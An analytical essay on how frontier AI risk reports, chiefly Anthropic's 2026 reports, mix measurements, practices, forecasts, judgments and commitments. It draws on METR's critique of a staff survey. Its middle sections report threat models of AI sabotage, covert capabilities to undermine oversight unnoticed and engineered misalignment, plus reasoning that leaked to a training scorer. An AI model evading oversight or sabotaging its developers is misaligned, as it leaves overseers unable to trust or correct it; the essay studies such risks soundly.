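# Separating verifiable facts from expert judgment in frontier AI risk reports

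## What does a frontier AI risk report claim, and what kinds of claim are they?

In a frontier AI risk report, a developer of highly capable AI models assesses whether one of its own models could contribute to a catastrophe and describes the safeguards against that. The developer relies largely on its own tests. A few pages of a report may contain a benchmark score, a description of a content filter, a guess about next year's models and a verdict such as "very low risk". These statements call for different kinds of trust because a reader would have to check them in quite different ways to find an error.

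Risk reports grew out of voluntary policies. In September 2023, AI companies began to publish protocols that explain how they will test their models for severe risks and what they will do if a test reveals danger. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which a panel of outside experts graded nine companies, urged four of them (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) to publish a full safety framework.

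A policy sets out intentions, while system cards and risk reports give results. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is published with a particular model and describes its test results and safeguards. Google DeepMind puts full results in a safety report and a summary in the model card. A risk report has a broader scope. Anthropic tried out the form in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger that the company's models might act on aims their developers never intended.

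Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first full risk report under the company's current voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It is broader than the company's system cards. It covers security controls and other safeguards as well as model capabilities, and it considers the company's activities as a whole, including models that only staff use. It also gives an overall rating for each of four dangers: sabotage by AI models, automated research and development, the production of known chemical or biological weapons, and the production of novel ones. Under the policy, the company publishes a new Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a model.

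### What counts as a catastrophe, and who reads about it

Developers and legislators define "catastrophic risk" differently. Anthropic uses the phrase for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and adopts no statutory definition. California's 2025 statute, SB 53, sets a much lower bar. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a chemical weapon or a model's evasion of its developer's control.

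OpenAI uses both scales. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, uses figures close to California's. Its voluntary *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A chemical attack that killed sixty people would therefore count as a catastrophe under Californian law but fall below OpenAI's voluntary threshold, and probably below Anthropic's too. Given the same evidence, a developer's claim that catastrophic risk is "very low" may be right under one of these definitions and wrong under another.

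Regulators receive some of this material directly. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model, and may include them in a system card. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. According to the law firm BCLP, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the European Commission's AI Office a safety and security report before they market a model. Elected politicians ask for more when they think the public account lacks detail. In a letter about three security incidents, Rep. Casar's office pressed Anthropic to publish a report with a complete timeline and the full findings of an outside review.

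A risk report informs decisions inside the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide on any resulting plans for development or deployment. The report then goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted text and can compare the public version with what they know.

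Members of the public mostly cannot check a developer's claims themselves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers publish information and independent parties check it. Investors have a narrower interest in what a model's dangers might cost the company. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its release, citing national security. Shareholders who want to know how likely such an order is have reason to read the developer's own account of its models.

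### Five kinds of claim

A measurement reports the result of a stated test or count, which another party with access could repeat. In February Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, solved on average 21.24 of 45 problems in the hard subset of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software engineering tasks. If someone reran the test under the same conditions and the model solved 12, that would cast serious doubt on the figure. The problems are public, so an outsider who pays for access to the model can try to repeat the test. Outsiders need an invitation from the company to rerun its internal test suites.

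Statements of practice describe what the developer did or has in place, and records can confirm or refute them. Anthropic's February list of protections against weapons misuse included classifier guards, which are filters that screen conversations in real time for dangerous content. Logs can show whether a filter was running on a given day. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in its August Risk Report that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off. Outside readers had no way to discover that gap, which became public because the company, which holds the records, published it.

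A forecast is a claim about a future event or capability, so readers can only check it later. In February, Anthropic predicted that the general public, major governments and large technology companies would all use Opus 4.6 to a substantial degree. Readers can eventually check that prediction, although Anthropic has the best data on the answer. Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic wrote that AI models "could, in the next few years" exceed human capabilities across a broad range. It is hard to name an outcome that would contradict "could". Readers can score a forecast only if it gives an event and a date, and a forecaster who uses a weaker verb commits to less.

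A judgment is a conclusion that experts draw from evidence and that no single test settles. An example is Anthropic's February rating of sabotage risk as "very low but not negligible". Neither a catastrophe nor a year without one would strictly prove whether the rating was right, since unlikely things do happen. A critic can show that the evidence fails to support a judgment, which takes expertise and access to the evidence. METR had both, and in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* it judged the support for Anthropic's conclusion on automated research inadequate. A critic can also show that the people who signed a judgment did not believe it, but this takes private messages or the testimony of colleagues, which outsiders rarely see without a court order or a whistleblower.

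Judgments also change. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The February rating may still have been a reasonable reading of what the company knew at the time, and the only way to tell is to check the evidence available then.

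A commitment is a statement of what the developer will do, which it can keep or break. Many commitments are easy to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations publicly. Fortune (2025) reported the following April that Google had published no model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a week after a spokesperson had first called one "forthcoming". Anyone could confirm online that the model card was missing.

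Other promises are less binding. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap contains dated goals that the company describes as public goals, not "hard commitments". On May 5, 2026, ten days before the deadline for the first phase of an ambitious security research project, Anthropic moved the date to September 30 and explained that it had put the resources into another safety goal. Readers can track the delay because the company logs such changes, but calling the promise broken would be an overstatement.

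A clause in the Anthropic policy commits the company, when a Risk Report describes a safeguard, either to keep its future practice in line with the description or to track and report noteworthy deviations, generally in later Risk Reports. The description is therefore also a limited promise about future practice. Because the company can keep that promise by reporting a deviation, the clause mainly helps keep the record accurate and does less to keep the safeguard in place.

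### One passage, clause by clause

Developers usually mix more than one kind of claim in a sentence. The executive summary of Anthropic's February report ends with two sentences that state its overall conclusion, and both use the words "we believe" or "we currently believe". They contain the following claims.

| Words in the passage | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| "risks are low for each of our priority threat models" | Judgment | Evidence that, taken together, does not support "low" |
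| "our continued AI development and deployment to date" | Statement of practice | Records showing that the company had stopped either activity |
| "pass a societal cost-benefit test" | Judgment | A better weighing of the same harms and benefits |
| "keeping our company in position to carry out" activities that may do good | Forecast | The activities never happen, or they do no good |

The last three rows come from a single sentence. Its statement of practice is trivial, since nobody doubts that Anthropic went on developing and deploying AI. The forecast label is debatable because "in position" could describe the company's present standing, but the benefits that are supposed to justify the risk are mostly in the future. Because one "we believe" covers all three claims, a hurried reader could take the whole sentence as opinion and check none of it.

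In the table just before the passage, Anthropic rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty". The passage's closing sentence keeps "low" but omits the uncertainty. Neither sentence in the passage contains a measurement, so a reader who wants one has to find the test results for each danger in the body of the report and work out how much of the conclusion they support.

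### Why a measurement can contain an opinion

Interpreting test results also involves judgment. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on one of Anthropic's internal research suites, which tests whether a model can carry out machine-learning and alignment research by itself. Anthropic had set a threshold of 0.6, below which it would treat the suite as ruling out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The score is a measurement, but the threshold came, in the company's words, from "the evaluation suite designer's judgment".

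If the designer had set the threshold at 0.65 instead of 0.6, the model's score of 0.613 would have fallen below it, and the suite would have counted as reassuring evidence. A second laboratory could reproduce that score exactly without learning whether 0.6 was the right threshold. The designer also had to decide which tasks represent a researcher's work. Anthropic built the suite from training materials and scaled-down versions of its own projects. A model might do well on these and badly on the long, ill-defined problems of real research, or the reverse, though that seems less likely.

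OpenAI acknowledges the same difficulty in its framework, where it explains that its scalable tests measure proxies, or approximations of the capability of real concern. Some of these tests can help rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level, but a high score does not establish that it has. The final determination "reflects a holistic judgment" on all the evidence. OpenAI also treats a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, since better tools or more skilful prompting may get more out of the same model later. A low score may therefore mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not do enough to draw out its abilities.

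The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. There is a good case for this, because a developer who sets a number before the test cannot change the threshold after seeing the result without somebody noticing. But choosing the number is still a judgment, and a reader who sees only "0.6" may not realize that.

Ordinary wording blurs the line too. Anthropic writes in its summary that "evaluations show" Opus 4.6 can perform long software tasks "to a high standard". "Evaluations show" suggests a measurement, but "high" is an assessment on which two competent engineers could differ. Statements about safeguards also mix descriptions of practice, such as "we run a filter", with judgments, such as "the filter is effective". The five kinds are still useful, but the unit to classify is often smaller than the sentence. A critic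 may accept that "the model scored 0.613" and reject the separate claim that "0.6 marks the level of an entry-level researcher".

### Why investor law is a useful comparison

American securities law governs what companies tell investors, and judges applying it have long had to separate facts from opinions and forecasts in documents that companies write about themselves. Four of the law's basic ideas matter for risk reports.

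An error counts only if it is material. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important in making a decision. A hidden product defect that threatens the company's main source of income is almost certainly material, while a wrong page number is not.

Scienter, the state of mind that a fraud claim requires, is an intent to deceive. Most courts also accept recklessness, roughly an extreme disregard of an obvious danger of misleading people. An honest mistake does not qualify, even if it is careless.

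Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 applies to registration statements, the documents that companies file with the government before selling securities to the public. Buyers can sue if a registration statement contained a material false statement or left out a material fact, making it misleading. They do not have to prove intent. The company cannot defend itself by showing that it took care, but its directors and underwriters may be able to.

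Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 1942, is the general rule against securities fraud. It covers false or misleading statements made in connection with the purchase or sale of any security, whether the company makes them in a filing, a speech or a press release. A person suing under the rule must prove scienter, which means intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness.

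The comparison is useful because in both situations the company knows far more than its readers, has a strong interest in sounding reassuring, and mixes checkable figures with plans and hopes. Courts have had to decide when a sincere "we believe" can still mislead, and how much leeway to give predictions that turn out to be wrong. They have also had to consider the risk that companies will stop making forecasts if they fear a lawsuit over every mistaken one. California legislators have already borrowed some of the vocabulary in SB 53, which forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk.

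The main limit of the comparison is that investor law protects people who trade securities, who are mostly not the people a catastrophe would harm. Someone injured in an attack that an AI model made possible has no claim under Section 11 or Rule 10b-5, even if the developer's risk report was false, but a shareholder might have one for money lost on the shares. The two groups may also disagree about what is important. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid, so a very small chance of an enormous disaster may barely affect the share price, but the people it would harm have good reason to want to know about it.

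## How do current reports mark evidence, forecasts and judgments?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a rule for separating facts from conclusions in a Risk Report. Section 3.3 of version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, lists most of the required contents under two headings, "factual information" and "risk analyses". The kinds of claim that the main items call for don't fit these headings neatly, although the headings suggest that readers can check the first part and argue about the second.

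| What Anthropic must include | Heading in the policy | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess | Factual information | Judgment |
| Results of tests on each model | Factual information | Measurement |
| Safeguards in place on the coverage date | Factual information | Statement of practice |
| How effective those safeguards are | Factual information | Judgment |
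| Risk that remains despite the safeguards | Risk analyses | Judgment |
| Whether the benefits justify the risk | Risk analyses | Judgment |
| Plans to monitor and reduce the risk | Risk analyses | Commitment |

It is a fact that Anthropic used a certain criterion to choose which risks get a chapter, but whether the criterion is a good one is a matter of judgment. Offensive hacking does not get a chapter, although *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary for security specialists, calls it "the single heaviest driver of change in the whole document" because it affects the misalignment rating, the incident lists and several decisions about safeguards.

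A claim about how well a safeguard works is also a judgment, even when tests support it. In August Anthropic described its defenses against distillation, in which an outsider trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The company tested them by training models on transcripts from its live service. With the defenses on, the trained models gained clearly less skill in coding and hacking, while the results in biology were mixed. These results are measurements, but Anthropic's description of the defenses as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them is a judgment. Both the measurements and the judgment belong under "factual information".

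Redactions make some statements of practice harder to use. Anthropic lists ten controls against theft of its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. According to the same commentary, the public version withholds caveats on six of the ten. The policy requires the company to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to justify it briefly, but readers still cannot tell which six controls are affected.

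Section 3.3 does not require a sample size, a stated level of confidence or the name of whoever made a judgment. Anthropic decides whether to include them report by report.

### Eight numbered claims

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026. The 186-page report describes the company's models as they stood on July 15. The chapter on misalignment focuses on Mythos 5 and on Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that only staff use. Anthropic builds its argument there from eight numbered claims, several with numbered sub-claims.

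Anthropic defines misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation performed by a model", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). A computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. Anthropic adds that full understanding might require tools that do not exist yet. Nobody can count such computations today, so the company has to infer how common they are from behavior.

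Anthropic then breaks the risk into factors. For each of three kinds of misalignment, it multiplies three quantities and adds up the results:

risk = sum of (probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents)

Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of misalignment: misalignment it has reason to think exists, unknown misalignment that appears across a broad range of inputs ("pervasive"), and unknown misalignment that appears only under narrow conditions ("context-dependent"). Mowshowitz points out that the formula is an accounting identity. Because it is true by definition, it adds no evidence, and its result depends on the estimates that go into it, which Anthropic gives in words.

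| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Anthropic accepts that it occurs | "low" (Claim 2) | "likely to be mitigated" (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | "very unlikely" (Claim 3) | No separate claim | "somewhat likely to be mitigated" (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Included in Claim 4 | "low" (Claim 4) | "likely to be mitigated" (Claim 5) |

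The remaining claims support the calculation without being part of it. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine Anthropic's oversight unnoticed. If it is false, many of the other claims fail, because Anthropic often reasons that it would have seen serious misalignment if there were any. Claim 7 is that the company has considered enough of the ways harm could occur. Claim 8 is that deliberately engineered misalignment poses a low risk.

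Numbering the claims makes it easier for critics to specify what they dispute. Mowshowitz accepts Claim 3 but rejects Claim 6, because he thinks misalignment that has escaped detection has probably escaped prevention too. He finds the list of threats behind Claim 7 useful but insufficient. Anthropic can answer each of these points separately.

The warnings are harder to match with the claims. The argument for Claim 1 starts on page 27, but the company's admission that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes is in a section that starts on page 67, so someone who reads only the argument will miss it.

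### Words without numbers

Anthropic's argument for Claim 3 relies heavily on probability words. It has four sub-claims, each based on a different body of evidence about whether unknown pervasive misalignment is present. Anthropic judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models and, separately, on its assessment of the current ones. It judges it "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment and, separately, on a review of the actual training processes. From these four sub-claims, Anthropic concludes that it is "very unlikely".

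That step can be sound. Suppose, using invented figures, that each body of evidence alone would move a reader from even odds to three to one against. If the four were independent, together they would give odds of 81 to one against, a probability of about 1.2%, whereas if they all contained the same information, the probability would stay at 25%. The truth presumably lies in between, and some of the evidence overlaps, since both the experience with earlier models and the assessment of current ones depend on Claim 1. Without Anthropic's own figures, readers cannot tell how much independence the company assumed.

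Mowshowitz sees no strict definition separating "very low" risk from "low" or "medium", so he calls the conclusion "kind of vibey". But Anthropic does use numbers elsewhere in the report. For novel biological weapons, it estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced group makes an attempt, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident.

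Multiplying the three lowest figures gives 1 in 200,000 for one group, and multiplying the three highest gives 1 in 500. Mowshowitz reports overall estimates of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which are ten times as high at both ends. An assumption of ten such groups would explain the difference.

These percentages are still expert guesses, but they show that the highest estimate is 400 times the lowest, which the word "low" does not convey. They also give critics a specific claim to dispute. Mowshowitz thinks 5% to 20% is far too low for the last step, especially for accidents, and objects that Anthropic treats the top of its own range as a ceiling despite the uncertainty in the model. For misalignment, where he has only the word "low", he says he would be inclined to call the risk "medium", so it is unclear how much he and the company disagree.

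### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic attributed the higher misalignment rating to greater overall uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity tests, but wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The published rating is therefore one step higher than the one Anthropic thinks its arguments likely support, and a reader who works through all eight claims will not arrive at it.

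Such an adjustment makes sense because an argument can look sound and still rest on a mistaken picture of how models behave, and a series of surprises should lower confidence in that picture. The incidents were themselves evidence about the models, so uncertainty and new evidence are hard to separate here, although The Next Web reported that the change reflected only uncertainty. Anthropic did not show the size of the adjustment, which it could have done by giving the rating before and after.

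Mowshowitz agrees with allowing for uncertainty but finds an inconsistency. Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk cannot be smaller than any of its parts. If "low" means the same thing throughout, the arguments never supported a total risk of "very low". Anthropic could be using the word more loosely in Claim 8, but then readers need to know that.

On June 25, 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had rated alignment risk "low" in the executive summary and "very low" in the body. The mismatch was probably a drafting slip, and the company recorded the correction in a public changelog. A proofreader would have been more likely to catch it if the two ratings had been 1% and 5%.

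Readers learned of disagreement over the August rating from a review that Anthropic published in the report. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review the draft and gave it access to internal messages, documents and code. According to the review, the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The review also makes three criticisms, including that one section is "more reassuring than the full record supports". The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the criticisms fair and acknowledged that, with more time, two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail.

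A review by one of the company's own models is weak evidence that the assessment is right, and the review opens with a disclosure of that conflict of interest. Still, the public learned a fact about the rating from the review that they would not have learned from "we assess the risk as low". A dissenting employee's reasons would have been even more useful.

A rating can also stay the same while the definition behind it changes. Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as low with substantial uncertainty in both February and August. In February, it judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help already well-resourced groups produce such weapons. By August, it thought its models might give relevant groups significant help, but it had also changed the threshold from AI that could "significantly help" such groups to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic lists this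 change near the front of the report, but a reader who compares only the two ratings would miss both the new threshold and the new judgment about what the models can do.

### Automated research after the tests saturated

Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low" in August, with less confidence than before. The security commentary describes this rating as unchanged, but the table in February's report listed the risk as "very low".

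Confidence fell because the company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer detect improvement. A saturated test cannot show that a new model is safe or that it is dangerous.

As a partial replacement, Anthropic used CoBench, a test that measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that the company's staff have already solved. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. The scores are measurements, but the 85% figure is a judgment, as the 0.6 threshold was in February.

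According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. That lowers Mythos Preview's score, so the selection may account for some of Model 2's eight-point lead over it.

The second test for this danger in Anthropic's policy is whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. In the company's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined factor of nine. A doubled pace would fit two such years into one, for a factor of 81. To apply the test, the company must compare the actual pace with the pace it would have expected without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe. It must then decide whether it is "plausible" that automation accounts for much of the difference. An expected doubling also counts, so a forecast can trigger the threshold.

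Anthropic concluded that its research had become significantly faster but not twice as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside nonprofit METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed this early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data, so lack of access probably doesn't explain the difference. Informed people can disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed, and a report that states only "not crossed" hides this.

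Anthropic relied partly on interviews for fields other than AI, whereas in February it had used a survey of 16 employees to support part of its case on AI research. One interviewee estimated that AI had sped up robotics research by 10%. Attributing the figure to an interviewee shows readers that it is one person's impression, which they could mistake for a measurement if it appeared alone in a table of results.

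An interviewee expected the first general-purpose chip that can stably convert biological information into digital form in three to five years. That forecast names an event and a period, so readers can check it in 2031. Anthropic's statement about the effects of fully automated research is much harder to score because it doesn't commit anyone to a prediction. Anthropic calls the effects "at least plausible" and adds that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood", which is honest about the state of opinion and more informative than an adjective everyone had agreed on.

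### The eleven-month gap

Section 3.3 has a separate heading for deviations from the described safeguards, which Anthropic has promised to report. In the most serious case in August, bioweapon filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms that outside contractors use to rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have caught.

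The Next Web's account lets readers separate the claims. Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search the saved conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams. Another 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Up to this point, the account consists mostly of counts, with a method that another team could repeat.

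Anthropic judged from these results that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk. That judgment depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Staff read none of the unflagged conversations in the check that The Next Web describes. Anthropic also relied on most conversations being short, reasoning that serious help with a weapon would take long and repeated contact.

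Anthropic now writes that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" in its February report. The report contained no false number on this point, and a reader could have checked every safeguard in it without finding the omission. Anthropic has raised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". It also sees an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", a useful warning because it follows from a specific failure.

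Anthropic made another correction of this kind. During training, a model's written reasoning was supposed to stay hidden from the process that scored its answers, but some of it leaked. Anthropic estimated that the leaks affected 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 0.27% for Opus 4.8, and admitted that it had previously believed, wrongly, that it had removed almost all of them. A company can sincerely state a practice like "we keep the reasoning separate" and not discover that the statement is wrong until someone looks for exceptions.

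The security commentary calls the rating words "the least interesting content in the document" and describes the incident accounts as "specific, falsifiable claims about a real system with real gaps". That is a fair assessment of what an outsider can use. But a list of incidents does not establish the level of risk, so a reader who wants to know whether a model is safe to release still needs somebody's judgment.

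### The same questions for other documents

System cards appear more often than Risk Reports, and Anthropic has used some of the August Risk Report's structure in them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, keeps the "low" misalignment rating and gives the same reason for it. Its chapters on weapons and automated research place sections titled "What we measured" before the conclusions. Four questions show how the two documents differ.

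| Question | August Risk Report | September system card |
|---|---|---|
| Do results come with a method and sample size? | Yes for the contractor conversations | The card identifies the version of the model tested; its summary gives few sample sizes |
| Does a judgment have a named source? | Usually "we"; some estimates come from a single interviewee | "We judge" and "we assess", meaning the company |
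| Do forecasts and plans have dates? | Three to five years for the chip; no date for the effects of automated research | Some cybersecurity access will come "in the near future" |
| Can readers see disagreement? | Yes, on the misalignment rating and on the likelihood of harm from automated research | The card includes a review by Claude and describes METR's findings as consistent with the company's |

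The card also shows how a label can change the meaning of a result. In a test of its ability to run political or social influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a harmful-manipulation threshold. Anthropic classified the result as "inconclusive" because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, and readers can disagree with the label because the card also reports the score range. A low score against simulated people would be just as hard to interpret, so readers have reason to check whether Anthropic applies that objection equally to reassuring results.

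OpenAI candidly labels the last step of a capability assessment "holistic judgment", but the label does not show which parts of the assessment rest on tests. Readers who see only Google DeepMind's model card, and not the fuller safety report, have to take more of the reasoning on trust.

Anthropic disclosed failures in its safeguards, and The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own. This makes Anthropic's record look worse than those of companies that may have had similar problems and not reported them. Mowshowitz considers the August disclosures modestly good news, assuming they are representative, but bad news if Anthropic held back many more. Readers cannot tell which is true from the report alone, because Anthropic chose the incidents and fully redacted at least one.

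## What went wrong when a staff survey was used to rule out a capability?

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", relying largely on a survey of sixteen employees' opinions on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace a junior colleague. Outsiders can reconstruct how the company got from those opinions to the rating because Anthropic published the raw answers in the model's system card and METR, which had seen the questionnaire, published a detailed critique in May.

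The capability in question was full automation of an entry-level remote researcher's work. Anthropic deliberately set this threshold high, so a model that can do most of a junior researcher's short tasks but cannot keep a project going for weeks falls below it. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to secure the model against theft and argue in writing that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

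Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of the automated tests Anthropic had built to rule the capability out. In one test, a model has to make a piece of code run faster, and Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speedup represents about 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the company's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work) and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. It still fell short on a few tasks, such as writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language. But Anthropic wrote that its determination rested "primarily on an internal survey". Mowshowitz responded "Yikes" to that in *Claude Opus 4.6*, although he agreed with the level of safeguards for the release and thought every other developer's system was worse.

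### From five to none

In the survey, technical staff judged whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Eleven chose that answer, three thought replacement was likely in that time, and two thought it was already possible.

Anthropic then contacted those five individually, because several of them had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with a belief in replacement. Some, for instance, doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to the system card, all five either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection.

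The card's section on the survey describes all of this, but its summary of the results gives the outcome as "0 of 16". In the Risk Report's table of evidence, Anthropic wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." The table omits the five original answers, which readers have to find by following a reference to the system card.

The sentence was also wrong. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be a good reason to set the first answer aside, but it doesn't make it a "no". The correct count was fifteen people below 50% and one unknown.

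In the system card, Anthropic states that none of the sixteen respondents believed the model could do the job with current or near-future tools. Shortly afterwards, it adds that some felt the model already could, "given sufficiently powerful scaffolding and tooling". Both statements can be true if those respondents were imagining better tools than anyone could build in three months, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they were.

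### METR's objections

METR published two versions of its review. The original covers the Risk Report as Anthropic first issued it, and the updated one assumes corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. In METR's grading, a "significant" issue adds meaningful uncertainty to a claim, and a "critical" one would probably change the report's main conclusion. METR found no critical issues.

| Problem | METR's grade |
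|---|---|
| The lowest answer covers everything from 0% to 50% | Significant |
| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their work | Significant |
| Ruling out full automation does not rule out a large acceleration | Significant |
| Anthropic gives no argument that AI research will be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant (original review only) |
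| The survey's title and wording may have invited reassuring answers | Minor |
| Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor |
| Anthropic left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements in scaffolding | Minor (original review only) |

The most serious problem was the coarse answer options. If all sixteen employees had privately put the chance at 45%, they would all have picked the lowest option. Anthropic could then have written the same sentence, even though a 45% chance is not "very low". METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

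The wording of the survey may have pushed answers in the same direction. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after ASL-4, the next of Anthropic's safety levels, and its opening said that staff answers would be a main input on ruling that level "out or in". METR didn't think it was inappropriate to mention the purpose, but found it plausible that the title and opening made reassuring answers somewhat more likely. It also thought the label on the table with the key question might lead staff to understate the model's abilities, because the label described capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

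METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed the five employees hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But because Anthropic followed up only with those five, even gentle questions could only reduce the number of worrying answers. If one of the other eleven had misread the question as being about a senior researcher, nobody would have found out. METR's grade of "minor" seems generous for a step that took the count from five to zero. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by asking all sixteen people to explain their answers.

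The small sample would have been a limitation even with perfect questions. If Anthropic had drawn sixteen employees at random and none had expected replacement, the result would still have been compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with about 17% of all staff expecting it. The actual sample was not random. Anthropic had deliberately looked beyond the heavy users who dominated earlier surveys, because heavy users' work might be unusually easy to automate. It recognized that people who use a model less also know less about what it can do.

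The missing "modest" is a smaller problem of the same kind. Staff had considered only modest improvements to the scaffolding, but without that word, the Risk Report implied that they had also ruled out larger ones.

### From one job to a catastrophe

Even if the survey had been flawless and Opus 4.6 really could not replace a junior researcher, that alone would not have justified Anthropic's rating. Anthropic also had to argue that a model with this limitation could not speed up AI research dangerously, and that AI research was a good guide to other fields.

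METR objected to the first step because AI can speed up research enormously without taking over all of it. In its example, AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyzes the results, while people decide what to study. If the work AI does had taken up 80% of a project's time (an invented figure) and AI cut that to almost nothing, the project would run about five times as fast. The people directing it would all keep their jobs, so a survey about replacing a researcher would not detect the speedup.

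On the second step, Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for the other risky fields because the company understands that field best. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, ideally one comparing early signs of automation across the risky fields. METR did not investigate the question in depth because it lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons.

METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating a key field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the evidence in the original Risk Report.

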